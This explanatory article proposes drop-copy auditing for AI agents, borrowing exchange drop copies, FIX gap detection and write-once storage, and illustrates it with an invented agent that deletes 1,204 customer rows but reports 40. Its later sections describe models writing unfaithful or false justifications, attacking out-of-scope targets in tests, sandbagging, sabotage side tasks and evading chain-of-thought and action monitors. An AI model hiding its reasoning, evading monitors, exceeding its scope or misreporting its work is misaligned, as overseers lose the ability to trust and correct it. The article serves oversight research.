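# Drop-Copy Auditing for AI Agents

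## What is drop-copy auditing?

Drop-copy auditing is a way to record what AI agents do. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, and often the only full record of those steps is written by the agent's own software. In drop-copy auditing, a separate system copies every action the agent takes. It sends each copy while the action is happening, over a path the agent cannot interfere with, to storage where nobody can change or delete it before a set date. A system missing even one of these four features is closer to an ordinary log file.

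The name comes from securities trading, where an exchange sends a firm's risk desk its own live copy of the firm's orders and executions. Phil Venables applied the term to AI in "High Frequency Trading and Lessons for Agentic AI", a post on his blog dated 2 May 2026. Venables was the first chief information security officer of Google Cloud and before that a partner at Goldman Sachs, according to the guest notes to Alice's *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*. According to a third-party summary, the post lists the drop copy alongside other safeguards from trading: checks on an order before it executes, circuit breakers that halt activity when it leaves its normal range, kill switches that let a person stop a system at once, and rate limits on how much a system may do in a given time. Unlike the other safeguards, the drop copy doesn't block anything.

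Other writers use different terms for much the same idea. o16g's *Agent Infrastructure* (2026), a short notice published the day after the post, recommended its "audit trails" to engineers without using the trading term. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) takes its name from aviation and proposes tamper-evident audit trails for agents on long tasks. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, meelod notes that people had already drawn parallels between trading controls and AI agents, and thinks the useful lesson is that fast automated systems need working controls before they fail, whatever form those controls take.

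### How an agent acts

The model inside an agent only produces text. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, turns that text into actions. It passes text to the model, runs the tools the model calls, and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together.

In a typical step, the harness sends the model the task and what has happened so far. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The harness carries out the call, some outside system changes (or fails to), and the harness adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This loop may repeat hundreds of times.

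An action is anything the agent does that has an effect outside its own text, such as running a command, calling a service or changing a file. Many models also produce a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. A chain of thought is not an action, whatever it says, because writing it changes nothing outside the text.

A trace is the record of an agent's run. It usually contains the messages, the tool calls and their results, and sometimes the chain of thought. Anthropic calls this a "transcript" and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the outside world when the run ends. In its example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

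### The 1,204 deleted rows

An invented case shows how much the two can differ. A developer at an online shop asks an agent to remove 40 test rows that colleagues added to the customer table while trying out the sign-up form. The agent has a tool that runs commands on the shop's live database. The agent sends a command to delete every customer whose email address contains "test".

That condition matches the 40 made-up entries and also 1,164 real customers whose addresses contain "contest", "latest" or the surname Testa. The database deletes all 1,204 rows, but the tool returns only "success". The agent then tells the developer that it has removed the 40 test rows.

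The agent could have made this error without lying. It repeated the figure 40 from its instructions, and no result contradicted it. But the developer now has a false report and no particular reason to doubt it. There are three different records of the event.

| Record | Who or what writes it | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | The model | "I removed the 40 test rows" | The command and the true count |
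| The harness log | The harness, in a file on the machine where the agent works | The developer's instruction, the exact delete command, the time (14:02:07), the result "success" | The number of rows deleted |
| The database's log | The database, which the shop has set to count rows | The same command at 14:02:07, with 1,204 rows deleted under the developer's account | The instruction, and any sign that an agent was involved |

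The last entry in the table reflects a common way of setting up agents. According to Docker, a company that makes software for packaging and isolating programs, most agents today have no identity of their own. They log in with a user's credentials, and every system they touch records their actions as that person's. The database's log therefore attributes the deletion of 1,204 customers to the developer.

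Reconciliation compares two independently made records of the same events to find what one of them lacks. Here, the harness log supplies the task and the agent, and the database's log supplies the count. The comparison works only if both records survive in their original form, and neither is very safe. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite, whereas operating systems have long protected their own logs. The database's log is harder for the agent to reach, but the agent holds the developer's credentials, so it can clear that log if the developer has the right to.

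### What each part adds

Copying every action matters because nobody knows in advance which one will need explaining. An operator who kept only the risky-looking commands might well have left out a routine clean-up of test data. INFORMS's *Cyber Resilience in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (2026) calls for a live record of "every action an agent takes, not just the prompts it receives". In the shop example, the prompt would have been a poor substitute for that record because the developer's instruction was sensible.

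*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what each copy should contain, and most of the list applies easily to the shop. An entry would hold the developer's instruction, the permissions in force at the time, the text of the command, the reply "success", the names of any other agents that had passed the task along, and the verdict of whatever automatic rule let the command through. The list also includes links to the earlier events that led to the action, which, according to the paper, take the most resources to record and search at scale. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) would have developers also log the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. That text is worth having, but it is the model's own account, and a faithful copy proves only that the model wrote it.

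A complete log can hold personal data and access credentials, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that this makes the log a target for attackers. If the shop's log kept the contents of the deleted rows, nobody could remove the details of those 1,164 customers from storage for years.

Sending the copy as each action happens shortens the time in which a record can be lost. If the harness held its log until the end of the run, a crash or an outsider who had taken control of the agent could erase it before it was sent. With a live copy, the delete command is on its way to storage at 14:02:07, before the agent has written its summary. The rows are already gone by then, but someone can investigate while the agent is still running and the shop's backups are fresh, instead of weeks later when a customer complains that her account has vanished.

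The path has to be out-of-band, meaning the agent cannot read from it, write to it or switch it off. This is the condition that ordinary agent logs most clearly fail. Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* that if a record depends on the agent reporting its own actions, a compromised agent can omit, invent or alter entries. They want the surrounding infrastructure to do the recording by fixed configuration, so that no entry depends on a model deciding to make it. Their paper presents a product of their employer, the data company Redpanda, and demonstrates a working design without measuring how well it withstands attack. Their argument doesn't really depend on the product, however. In the shop, the agent sincerely believed, as far as an agent can believe anything, that it had deleted 40 rows, so any log built from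 its own reports would have contained that number.

Akidau and colleagues treat the model, the program that runs it and its outside tools as untrusted, but they trust the platform and the administrators who configure it. An out-of-band path therefore protects the record from the agent but not from a dishonest or compromised operator.

Write-once, read-many (WORM) storage partly solves that problem. A system can write a record once and people can read it many times, but the storage blocks any change or deletion before a set date. An out-of-band path protects a record in transit, and the storage protects it after it arrives, including from an employee who wants to change the 1,204 to a 40 to avoid embarrassment. How much protection the shop gets depends a good deal on who administers the storage.

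Drop-copy auditing requires more than the emerging official standard. Bengio and colleagues find regulators and standards bodies converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive enough to reconstruct what a system decided. A company could arguably satisfy that wording with a log sent once a day from the same machine the agent works on.

### Altered records and missing records

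People often confuse "tamper-evident" with "tamper-resistant". A tamper-resistant record is hard or impossible to change, while a tamper-evident record may be easy to change, but anyone who checks it can detect the change. If someone at the shop tries to edit the stored count from 1,204 to 40, the edit fails on write-once storage. In a log that is only tamper-evident, the edit succeeds, and an auditor who later runs the check can tell that somebody altered an entry but might not be able to recover the original figure.

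Published work uses terms for tamper protection loosely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists hash chains alongside append-only storage under "tamper-resistant logging". A hash chain is a list of records, each with a short fingerprint computed from its own content and the previous record's fingerprint. On its own, it doesn't prevent overwriting but makes it detectable, provided that whoever overwrites a record cannot also recompute all the later fingerprints. Akidau and colleagues use a stronger term, "tamper-proof", for their transcripts, but given whom they say they trust, this can only mean that the agent cannot tamper with them.

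Both terms concern integrity, which means that no stored record was altered. Completeness is a separate property, which means that every event was recorded in the first place. A log can have perfect integrity and still be badly incomplete. If the shop's agent had found a database password in an old settings file and used it to connect directly, without going through its usual tool, the harness log would contain no entry for the deletion. The records in the log would still be intact in write-once storage and their fingerprints would match, so an auditor who checked only for alterations would find nothing wrong.

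## How does a drop copy work in trading?

A trading firm's own records can go wrong in much the same way as the online shop's. The firm's software sends orders to an exchange, receives the results and uses them to calculate what the firm owns. If a fault makes the software skip a result, the calculated figure will be wrong, and nothing else in the firm's records will reveal the error. A drop copy gives the firm a second figure from a different source.

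The Futures Industry Association's *Drop Copy Recommendations* (2013) defines a drop copy as a report of a participant's executions on a trading venue, generated as close to real time as possible. An execution is a completed trade or a completed part of one. A working group of trading firms, brokers and exchanges wrote the recommendations.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a firm wants to buy 1,000 shares in a company and owns none yet. Its trading program sends the order over a trading session, a connection that carries the firm's orders to the exchange and the exchange's replies back. The exchange accepts the order, and its matching system pairs it with sell orders from other firms. No single seller is offering 1,000 shares, so the order fills in four pieces of 300, 200, 400 and 100.

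For each piece, the exchange issues an execution report giving the price, the number of shares in that fill, the running total and the number still to buy. The exchange sends the report over the trading session to the firm's program, which updates the firm's position. It also sends a duplicate over a separate session to the firm's risk desk, or to the clearing firm that must cover the firm's trades if the firm can't.

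CME Group, which runs several of the largest futures exchanges, sends its drop copies on a dedicated path. The interface is read-only, so a risk manager who spots a problem there has to cancel the orders another way.

The duplicate has the same format as the original, so a firm that fed both into one system could easily count every trade twice. Many exchanges use a messaging standard called FIX (Financial Information eXchange), which gives every field a number, or tag. On the cryptocurrency exchange Bullish, a "Y" in tag 797 marks a message as a copy, according to the exchange's *FIX Drop Copy*. The tag does not verify who created the message.

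CME copies only the messages it sends to the firm, so an order lost on its way to the exchange won't appear in the drop copy. The Futures Industry Association wanted exchanges to include more of the firm's side in the feed, including details of the original order and any requests to change or cancel it. The database's log in the shop example similarly lacked the developer's instruction.

### Why a feed of cleared trades is not enough

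Trading firms can also get a feed of cleared trades. Clearing happens after the trade, when a clearing house steps in between buyer and seller and guarantees that each will get what the other owes. According to the Futures Industry Association, drop copies differ from this feed because exchanges generate them at execution, before clearing, and because they may include events other than trades, such as order rejections, changes and cancellations.

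Those extra events can matter more than the trades. For example, a firm's faulty program might send the same order to buy 1,000 shares five hundred times, at a price slightly too low for any seller to accept. Nothing would trade, so the cleared-trade feed would stay empty. But the firm would have open orders for half a million shares, and a small fall in the price could fill all of them. A drop copy that includes order events would show the exchange accepting each order.

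Drop copies are particularly useful to brokers that provide sponsored access, which lets a client who is not a member of the exchange trade there directly under the broker's membership. According to the Futures Industry Association, these brokers use drop copies to see when a client is nearing its limits, when its activity changes unusually during the day, or when a position grows in an account that is only supposed to be closing positions. In each case, the recommended response is to talk to the client. That works when a client is drifting towards a limit, but it's slow when a program is sending hundreds of orders a second.

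### Finding a lost message

A live copy is only useful if its recipient can tell when part of it is missing. Under the FIX Trading Community's *Technical Specification* (2020), every message in a session carries a sequence number, which starts at 1 and rises by one each time. The recipient keeps track of which number should come next rather than acknowledging each message, so if 104 arrives when 103 was due, it detects a gap. A damaged message also creates a gap, because the recipient discards it and the next good message has a higher number than expected.

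A receiver can't use sequence numbers to detect the loss of the latest message until another one arrives, which might take a while in a quiet market. FIX therefore requires each side to send a heartbeat when it has sent nothing for an agreed number of seconds. A heartbeat is a short message that contains no trading information but still uses the next sequence number. If the network lost message 104, the receiver would detect the gap when heartbeat 105 arrived.

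Heartbeats also help the recipient tell a market with no trades from a dead connection. If nothing arrives within the agreed interval, the recipient sends a test request containing an identifier that the other side must return. According to the standard, a malfunctioning system may keep sending heartbeats, so the returned identifier is better evidence that the other side is still working.

How quickly this exposes a failure depends on the settings. At Turquoise, a share-trading venue owned by the London Stock Exchange Group, the server sends a test request after three silent intervals and disconnects after three more, according to LSEG's technical manual for drop copies, *TQ203* (2025). With an interval of 30 seconds, a dead connection could last three minutes before the server closed it.

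When a recipient finds a gap, it sends a resend request for the missing messages. It can set the later messages aside and request only the missing ones, or discard them and request everything from the gap onwards. Either way, under the standard, it should not process message 104 before message 103. The exchange resends each requested message under its original number and flags it as a possible duplicate.

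Some gaps are harmless. Heartbeats share their numbering with trade reports, so the missing message may have been a heartbeat, which nobody needs to see again. The exchange then tells the recipient to skip that number. FIX also lets a sender skip business messages it chooses not to resend, such as stale orders, which is more worrying for anyone who wants a complete record. The recipient can see that the sender skipped something but not what it was, so a log for auditing AI agents would need a stricter rule.

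### The missing 400 shares

Two separate faults now affect the order for 1,000 shares. The network loses the risk desk's copy of the 400-share fill, message 103 on the drop-copy session. The original report of that fill reaches the firm's trading system, but a bug stops the system from booking it.

| Event on the drop-copy session | Risk desk's total | Total in the firm's own system |
|---|---|---|
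| Message 101 arrives: 300 shares | 300 | 300 |
| Message 102 arrives: 200 shares | 500 | 500 |
| Message 104 arrives: 100 shares. The desk holds it and requests 103 | 500 | 600 |
| Message 103 arrives: 400 shares | 900 | 600 |
| The desk processes message 104 | 1,000 | 600 |

The firm owns 1,000 shares, but its system shows 600. If the trading program acts on the system's figure, it will buy another 400 and leave the firm with 1,400.

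The risk desk finds the error only because it dealt with the gap first. If it had ignored the missing number and added up the three messages it had, it would also have got 600. The two records would have matched, and reconciliation would not have shown that both were wrong, because it can't find an event that both records lack.

Execution reports usually include the total filled so far and the quantity still open, and the Futures Industry Association lists both among the fields critical to reconciliation. Message 104 would show 1,000 shares bought and none left to buy, so a careful recipient could work out that 400 were missing even before the resend arrived.

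Once the desk knows the totals differ by 400, it still has to find out which trade is responsible. Sequence number 103 doesn't help, because the drop-copy session and the trading session are numbered separately. The two records need a shared identifier. Turquoise gives each execution an identifier that stays unique across trading days, so the desk can find the exact fill that the trading system never booked. In the shop example, the harness log and the database's log shared only the text of the command and the time. That was enough to match one deletion, but an investigator would struggle to pair up the entries if several agents had sent the same command in the same second.

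The Futures Industry Association recommends that firms make this comparison in real time and alert trading and support staff to any persistent, unexplained discrepancy. Persistence matters because two feeds rarely arrive at exactly the same moment, so a brief mismatch may mean nothing. An end-of-day statement would arrive much too late to catch losses like those the broker Knight Capital ran up in well under an hour in 2012.

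### What different exchanges copy

Services sold as "drop copy" vary a good deal in what they include. CME copies execution reports, acknowledgements and trade busts, which are notices that the exchange has cancelled a trade. TMX's *Drop Copy* covers the Toronto Stock Exchange and its sister markets. It sends only trades and cancelled trades, not order messages, so the five hundred unfilled orders in the earlier example would not appear in it.

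Some venues let the recipient choose what a drop copy includes. Turquoise normally copies nine kinds of event, including rejected and expired orders, but it also offers a trades-only version. Coinbase's *Derivatives FIX Drop Copy Messages* describes a similar choice between trade executions and order status. Trades may be enough for a firm that only wants to check its position. For an AI agent, the equivalent of a trades-only copy would be a log that records successful commands but omits refused ones. An investigator would probably want to see the refusals, because a run of them can show what the agent was trying to do.

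The venues also differ in what they do when the recipient loses its connection. Bullish forwards an execution only if the drop-copy session is connected at the time, and by default it doesn't hold messages for a disconnected recipient. Turquoise automatically sends all the messages the recipient missed as soon as the recipient reconnects.

Sequence numbers may not reveal the kind of loss that Bullish's default allows. LSEG notes that a resend request applies only to messages the server sent. If Bullish never sends the executions that occur during an outage, they presumably never get a sequence number on the drop-copy session. The recipient would then reconnect, see unbroken numbering and have no reason to request a resend. It would need another record, such as the trading session's reports, to discover the missing trades.

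When a broker is monitoring sponsored clients on Turquoise, those clients can place orders only after the broker has connected to the drop-copy service. If the broker loses that connection and doesn't restore it within a set time, Turquoise blocks new orders from the clients and cancels their existing ones. Most of the proposals for recording AI agents would be stronger with a similar rule, because without one an agent can keep working after its log has failed.

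### Why firms trust the copy

A risk desk can rely on its drop copy mainly because the exchange produces it. The exchange matched the orders, so it has its own record of what traded. A trader who has lost track of a position, or wants to hide one, cannot edit the report before the risk desk sees it. If a trade turns out to be a mistake, the exchange corrects the record by sending another message. Coinbase, for example, sends a correction or cancellation that refers to the fill it already published, so the recipient has both the original and the change.

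Not every drop copy has this advantage. *Implementing drop copy messages* (Jörg), a thread on the FIX community's forum, discusses how a firm should report orders entered by another route back to its clients' systems. That kind of copy comes from the firm that handled the orders, so even if the copy is accurate, the client can't use it as an independent check on that firm.

Someone has to decide which activity a drop copy covers, even when the exchange makes the copy. At CME, the clearing firm normally has to approve a drop copy, but a firm with administrative control of its own trading identifier can create, change or delete its drop-copy groups without that approval. Bullish selects executions by trading account, and the list that links accounts to recipients can change in real time. Someone with access to these settings could hide trades from the risk desk by removing an account from the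 feed, without altering any messages. An AI agent must therefore have no more access to the settings than to the copy itself.

A drop copy also covers only trading on the venue that provides it. Aquis' *Drop Copy FIX Specification* (2024) lets a member of that European exchange combine all its trading sessions there in one feed, whichever messaging protocol each session uses. The feed would still omit trades on other exchanges, so a firm that trades on five exchanges needs drop copies from all five.

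Years of use in trading show that drop copies cope well with bugs and lost messages, but that record is much weaker evidence of how they would fare against a capable agent trying to get around them. The Futures Industry Association recommends keeping the connections, hardware and software for drop copies as independent of the trading systems as possible, and it uses the phrase "out-of-band risk monitoring", but its stated reason is that reports should keep flowing when a trading session loses its connection. Turquoise's drop-copy gateway doesn't support encryption between the venue and the recipient, although the FIX standard calls for it on ordinary internet-type connections.

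### How long the copies last

The exchange's feed is for watching trades as they happen, and it makes a poor archive. CME tells clients to request fewer than 2,500 of the most recent messages at a time, and it rejects requests for anything outside a 48-hour window. Turquoise restarts its numbering from 1 every trading day, so a message number doesn't identify a stored message without the date. Recipients that want last month's copies must have saved them themselves.

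Drop-copy messages may not contain everything an archive needs. In 2013 the Futures Industry Association put the fields required by rules on archiving trade reports on its "wish list" of improvements that exchanges might not be able to make immediately. Write-once storage entered finance through separate record-keeping rules, the best known of which is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4. A brokerage may well have both a drop copy and a write-once archive, but for different reasons, and different staff often look after them.

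Drop-copy auditing for AI agents combines the two, but it also needs a substitute for the exchange. Every trade on an exchange passes through one matching system that belongs to neither the buyer nor the seller, whereas an agent may change a file, send an email and query a database within a minute, all through unrelated systems.

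## Why is it not enough to read an agent's chain of thought afterwards?

Many agents write out their reasoning before each tool call, in anything from a line to several pages, and the harness often saves that text in the trace. An operator could read it when the run ends, without building a separate channel or paying for special storage.

Reading the chain of thought afterwards has four problems. The text describes what the model intended, which may differ from what happened. It may omit whatever drove the decision. It may be stored in a file that the agent can change, or with a provider that won't hand it over in full. By the time anyone reads it, the harm has been done. A drop copy can help with the gap between intention and outcome, with storage and, if someone reads it in time, with the delay. It does nothing about omissions, which researchers have measured in some detail.

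### Intentions and effects

In the shop example, the agent's chain of thought would probably have looked fine. The agent might have written that the developer wanted the test rows gone, that test accounts have "test" in their email addresses, and that one command could remove them all. This reasoning is honest but includes a bad assumption, and it wouldn't mention the 1,164 real customers because the model had no information about them.

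This is hard to avoid because the model describes its plan before the effect exists. In later reasoning, the model can discuss only as much of the result as the tool returned, which in the shop was the word "success".

An agent can also reason about the limits of its task and then exceed them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, on simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI examined a subset of runs that were more likely to provoke out-of-scope behaviour, and in all of them the model's reasoning considered the limits of the task. Astra still often went on to attack targets outside those limits. The test involved no real systems, and the reasoning frequently raised the possibility of a simulation,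 so this is weak evidence of how Astra would behave on a live network. But an auditor who took a discussion of limits as the sign of a safe run would have approved many runs that included out-of-scope attacks.

A drop copy fixes this because it records the command itself and the reply. If the database's log also survives, the auditor gets the count of 1,204 as well.

### Hints that models don't mention

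Researchers usually plant a hint to test whether reasoning text is a true account of a decision. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line favouring an option it didn't pick, such as one stating that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* gave two models hints and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Someone reading Claude's reasoning afterwards to find out why it gave those answers would have missed the cause about three times in four.

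In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of saying that they had followed the hints. This is worse for an auditor than an omission, because an auditor who might have questioned a gap in the reasoning tends to stop looking after reading a plausible argument.

Both models are old by now, and the percentages depend heavily on the grader. *Lie to Me* (2026) graded the same kind of evidence from open-weight models, which anyone can download, in two ways. An AI grader rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, meaning that the reasoning acknowledged the hint. An automated pipeline of text matching and a second model gave 82.6%. Most of the disagreement concerned two kinds of hint, so any single figure for faithfulness is somewhat suspect.

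In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object to the hint test. They argue that a hint can shape the steps a model writes even if the model never mentions it, so omitting the hint doesn't prove that the steps are false. Exame reports that for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava used small and medium-sized models in their experiments, but their argument doesn't depend on model size.

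The objection is good if the question is whether the chain of thought reflects the model's real computation, but it helps an auditor much less. Suppose a line on a web page leads an agent to delete a file. The reasoning might follow faithfully from that line and still give the auditor no way to find the page.

### The decline in 2026

Auditors need something closer to what researchers call monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Chain-of-thought monitorability covers only how much they can learn from the system's reasoning.

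In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at shaping their reasoning text on request. This was fairly reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning when asked probably can't clean it up to fool a monitor either.

Astra did much better on the same kind of test six months later. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters. OpenAI found that in chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words) long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When researchers told Astra not to reason about a trivia question, it described a mug on a sunlit desk and still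 got the answer right.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its Astra model, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The overview adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI also sees a need for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

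The caveat about adversarial tests applies to only part of the decline. Astra's reasoning was also less informative in tests where OpenAI gave it no reason to hide anything, mainly because it wrote less, and sometimes nothing. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. In two of the tests it didn't, because Astra's reasoning gave a seemingly independent rationale for answers that the researchers' intervention had shifted.

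A model that can solve a problem without written working leaves nothing to copy. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). With no written working, Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only solve problems estimated to take such a student up to about six minutes.

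OpenAI doesn't expect this to reverse by itself. In its November 2026 study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, it concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. It measured how much models can do without reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they write, and calls both measures imperfect proxies. The Russian business magazine Инк notes, however, that in some trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also see monitorability declining. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report for AISI, a government tester, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

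People disagree about the cause. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by Astra's use of a looped design, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before writing anything. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested the idea on small open models in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. When they told one model to conceal the factor that decided its answers, its monitorability score on logic problems fell from 77.9% to 41.8% as they doubled its loops from four to eight. But five of the eight kinds of task showed no comparable fall, and looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. OpenAI is quite confident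 that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

An operator planning an archive can expect the archived reasoning to become less detailed without settling that argument. A drop copy can't restore what the model never wrote. It would also preserve a false justification exactly, and a reader might trust the text more because it came from write-once storage.

### Who holds the text, and when anyone reads it

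Reasoning saved in an agent's ordinary log file is as easy to overwrite as anything else in the file. Sending the reasoning out-of-band along with the actions solves this problem, but only if the operator receives the reasoning in the first place.

The operator often doesn't see the full chain of thought, because the provider runs the model and decides how much of its reasoning to release. Even professional testers depend on that decision, and an online shop is unlikely to get better terms than a government institute such as AISI. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception and sabotage, had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being in a test with that of the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI also asked AISI to temporarily use only OpenAI's own models to process Astra's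 full reasoning. According to Exame, AISI said that this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

An operator who sees only the final answer can miss much of what the reasoning reveals. *Lie to Me* found that the open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that across a range of open-weight models, a monitor reading only answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning admitted the influence of a misleading hint. Models acknowledged the hint only in the answer in 0.5% of cases. In another 11.8% they didn't acknowledge it anywhere, so reading the full text wouldn't have revealed its influence either.

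Some providers offer a summary of the reasoning instead. A summary may keep more of the reasoning than the final answer does, but an auditor can't tell what it left out. A drop copy would secure the summary but wouldn't recover the missing reasoning.

Reading the chain of thought afterwards may also be too late to prevent harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors that review an agent's actions and reasoning as a core way to stop it before it causes harm. OpenAI runs such a monitor on all of Astra's tool use, and inside the company the monitor can page staff who can stop the work. A live drop copy gives a monitor something to read, but it prevents nothing if it goes unread until Monday. Reading the reasoning gives a monitor slightly more time because the reasoning comes before the action. In the shop, a monitor could have read the plan to match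 on the word "test" before the database received the command, though perhaps only a few seconds before.

### What actions hide

Reasoning text still has value. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that overseers have an unusual opportunity to look for "the intent to misbehave" in models that reason in human language. They describe the method as imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommend using it alongside other safeguards.

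Intent matters when an innocent action and a malicious one look the same. If the shop's agent had wanted to destroy customer records, it could have sent the same command. In a harder example from OpenAI, a model does badly on an important test, and nobody can tell conclusively from its actions alone whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose.

OpenAI compared reasoning with actions as evidence of what a model called Astra had done. A second model, the monitor, answered questions such as whether a planted hint had influenced Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Its score rewarded both catching real cases and correctly clearing the other runs, so it couldn't do well by flagging every run. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions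 and outputs. Guan and colleagues, who built the test suite, had found the same in 2025.

The advantage of reading the reasoning was smaller for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's and its actions revealed more. Part of the improvement in the actions was real, since Astra's final answers mentioned planted influences more often. Another part is less reassuring, because it came from Astra being worse at hiding violations.

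OpenAI tested monitors by instructing models to do a normal coding job while secretly completing a harmful side task. In this test, by contrast, monitors that could see actions were significantly better at detecting the sabotage than monitors that saw only reasoning. A monitor that saw the full record and was set to catch as much as possible missed almost none of the sabotage. The system OpenAI actually uses must also rank its alerts by urgency, and some of the sabotage did not receive the top rank, which pages the security team.

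The results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of bad behaviour. Wiping a database or disabling a safeguard leaves plain evidence in the commands, and OpenAI's tests indicate that actions alone would usually be enough to flag highly destructive behaviour. Deliberately mediocre work leaves no such evidence, so the reasoning may be the only clue. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports new research suggesting that monitoring can fail in this situation.

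### When more text makes the monitor worse

A monitor can catch fewer violations when it reads an agent's chain of thought as well as its actions, even though it has more information. In one AISI simulation, according to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of runs in which an older model, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. It missed the violation in 19% of runs when it saw only the actions, and in 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

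The published account does not give the number of records or explain the fall. AISI points to the risk that models from the same family share blind spots. The agent's explanations may also have persuaded the monitor, as they might persuade a busy human reviewer. Exame mentions other tests, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, in which the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor of actions had missed. The simulation is therefore a poor reason to discard the chain of thought, though it does justify care in how a monitor reads it.

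One simple precaution would be to have one monitor read only the actions and another read everything, and to investigate if either raises an alarm. In AISI's simulation, this would have caught at least the 81% that the actions-only monitor caught, since the second monitor could only add alarms. Running both monitors would cost more and produce more false alarms.

Monitoring only an agent's actions isn't a safe fallback, though. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's simulations, recent models evaded such a monitor more often than earlier ones. The monitor still caught nearly all of the violations that required the most complex actions.

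### What full logs reveal

Most benchmarks report only whether an agent passed or failed each task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should also read the logs, studying the instructions the agent received, every step it took and what it finally submitted.

Their case study used τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a written policy. The score is the share of tasks that an agent gets right on all five attempts, and 13 models averaged 20.8%. From the logs, they found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the policy, eight gave ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. With those tasks removed, the average was 40.0%.

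Some of that increase was inevitable, because the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing hard tasks raises the average. But the researchers checked each case by hand, and later learned that another team had already found many of the same problems.

Logs also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to let a pushy customer talk it into breaking the policy, for instance by giving an improper refund. A pass-or-fail score also can't distinguish a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error from one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code. Kirgis and colleagues think the reasoning is especially important because it often reveals intent before any action does. In one published example, OpenAI's model o3 considered doing badly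 on a test on purpose but then answered honestly, so its score was the same as if it had never considered it.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not make log analysis unnecessary, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also reject the view that only results matter, because a test exists to predict later behaviour, so a lucky or dangerous route to the right answer counts against the agent. They take the burden of reading more seriously, since long logs need AI models as judges, and those judges make mistakes of their own. But they argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but the easier job can still go badly, as with a monitor that misses 51% of violations.

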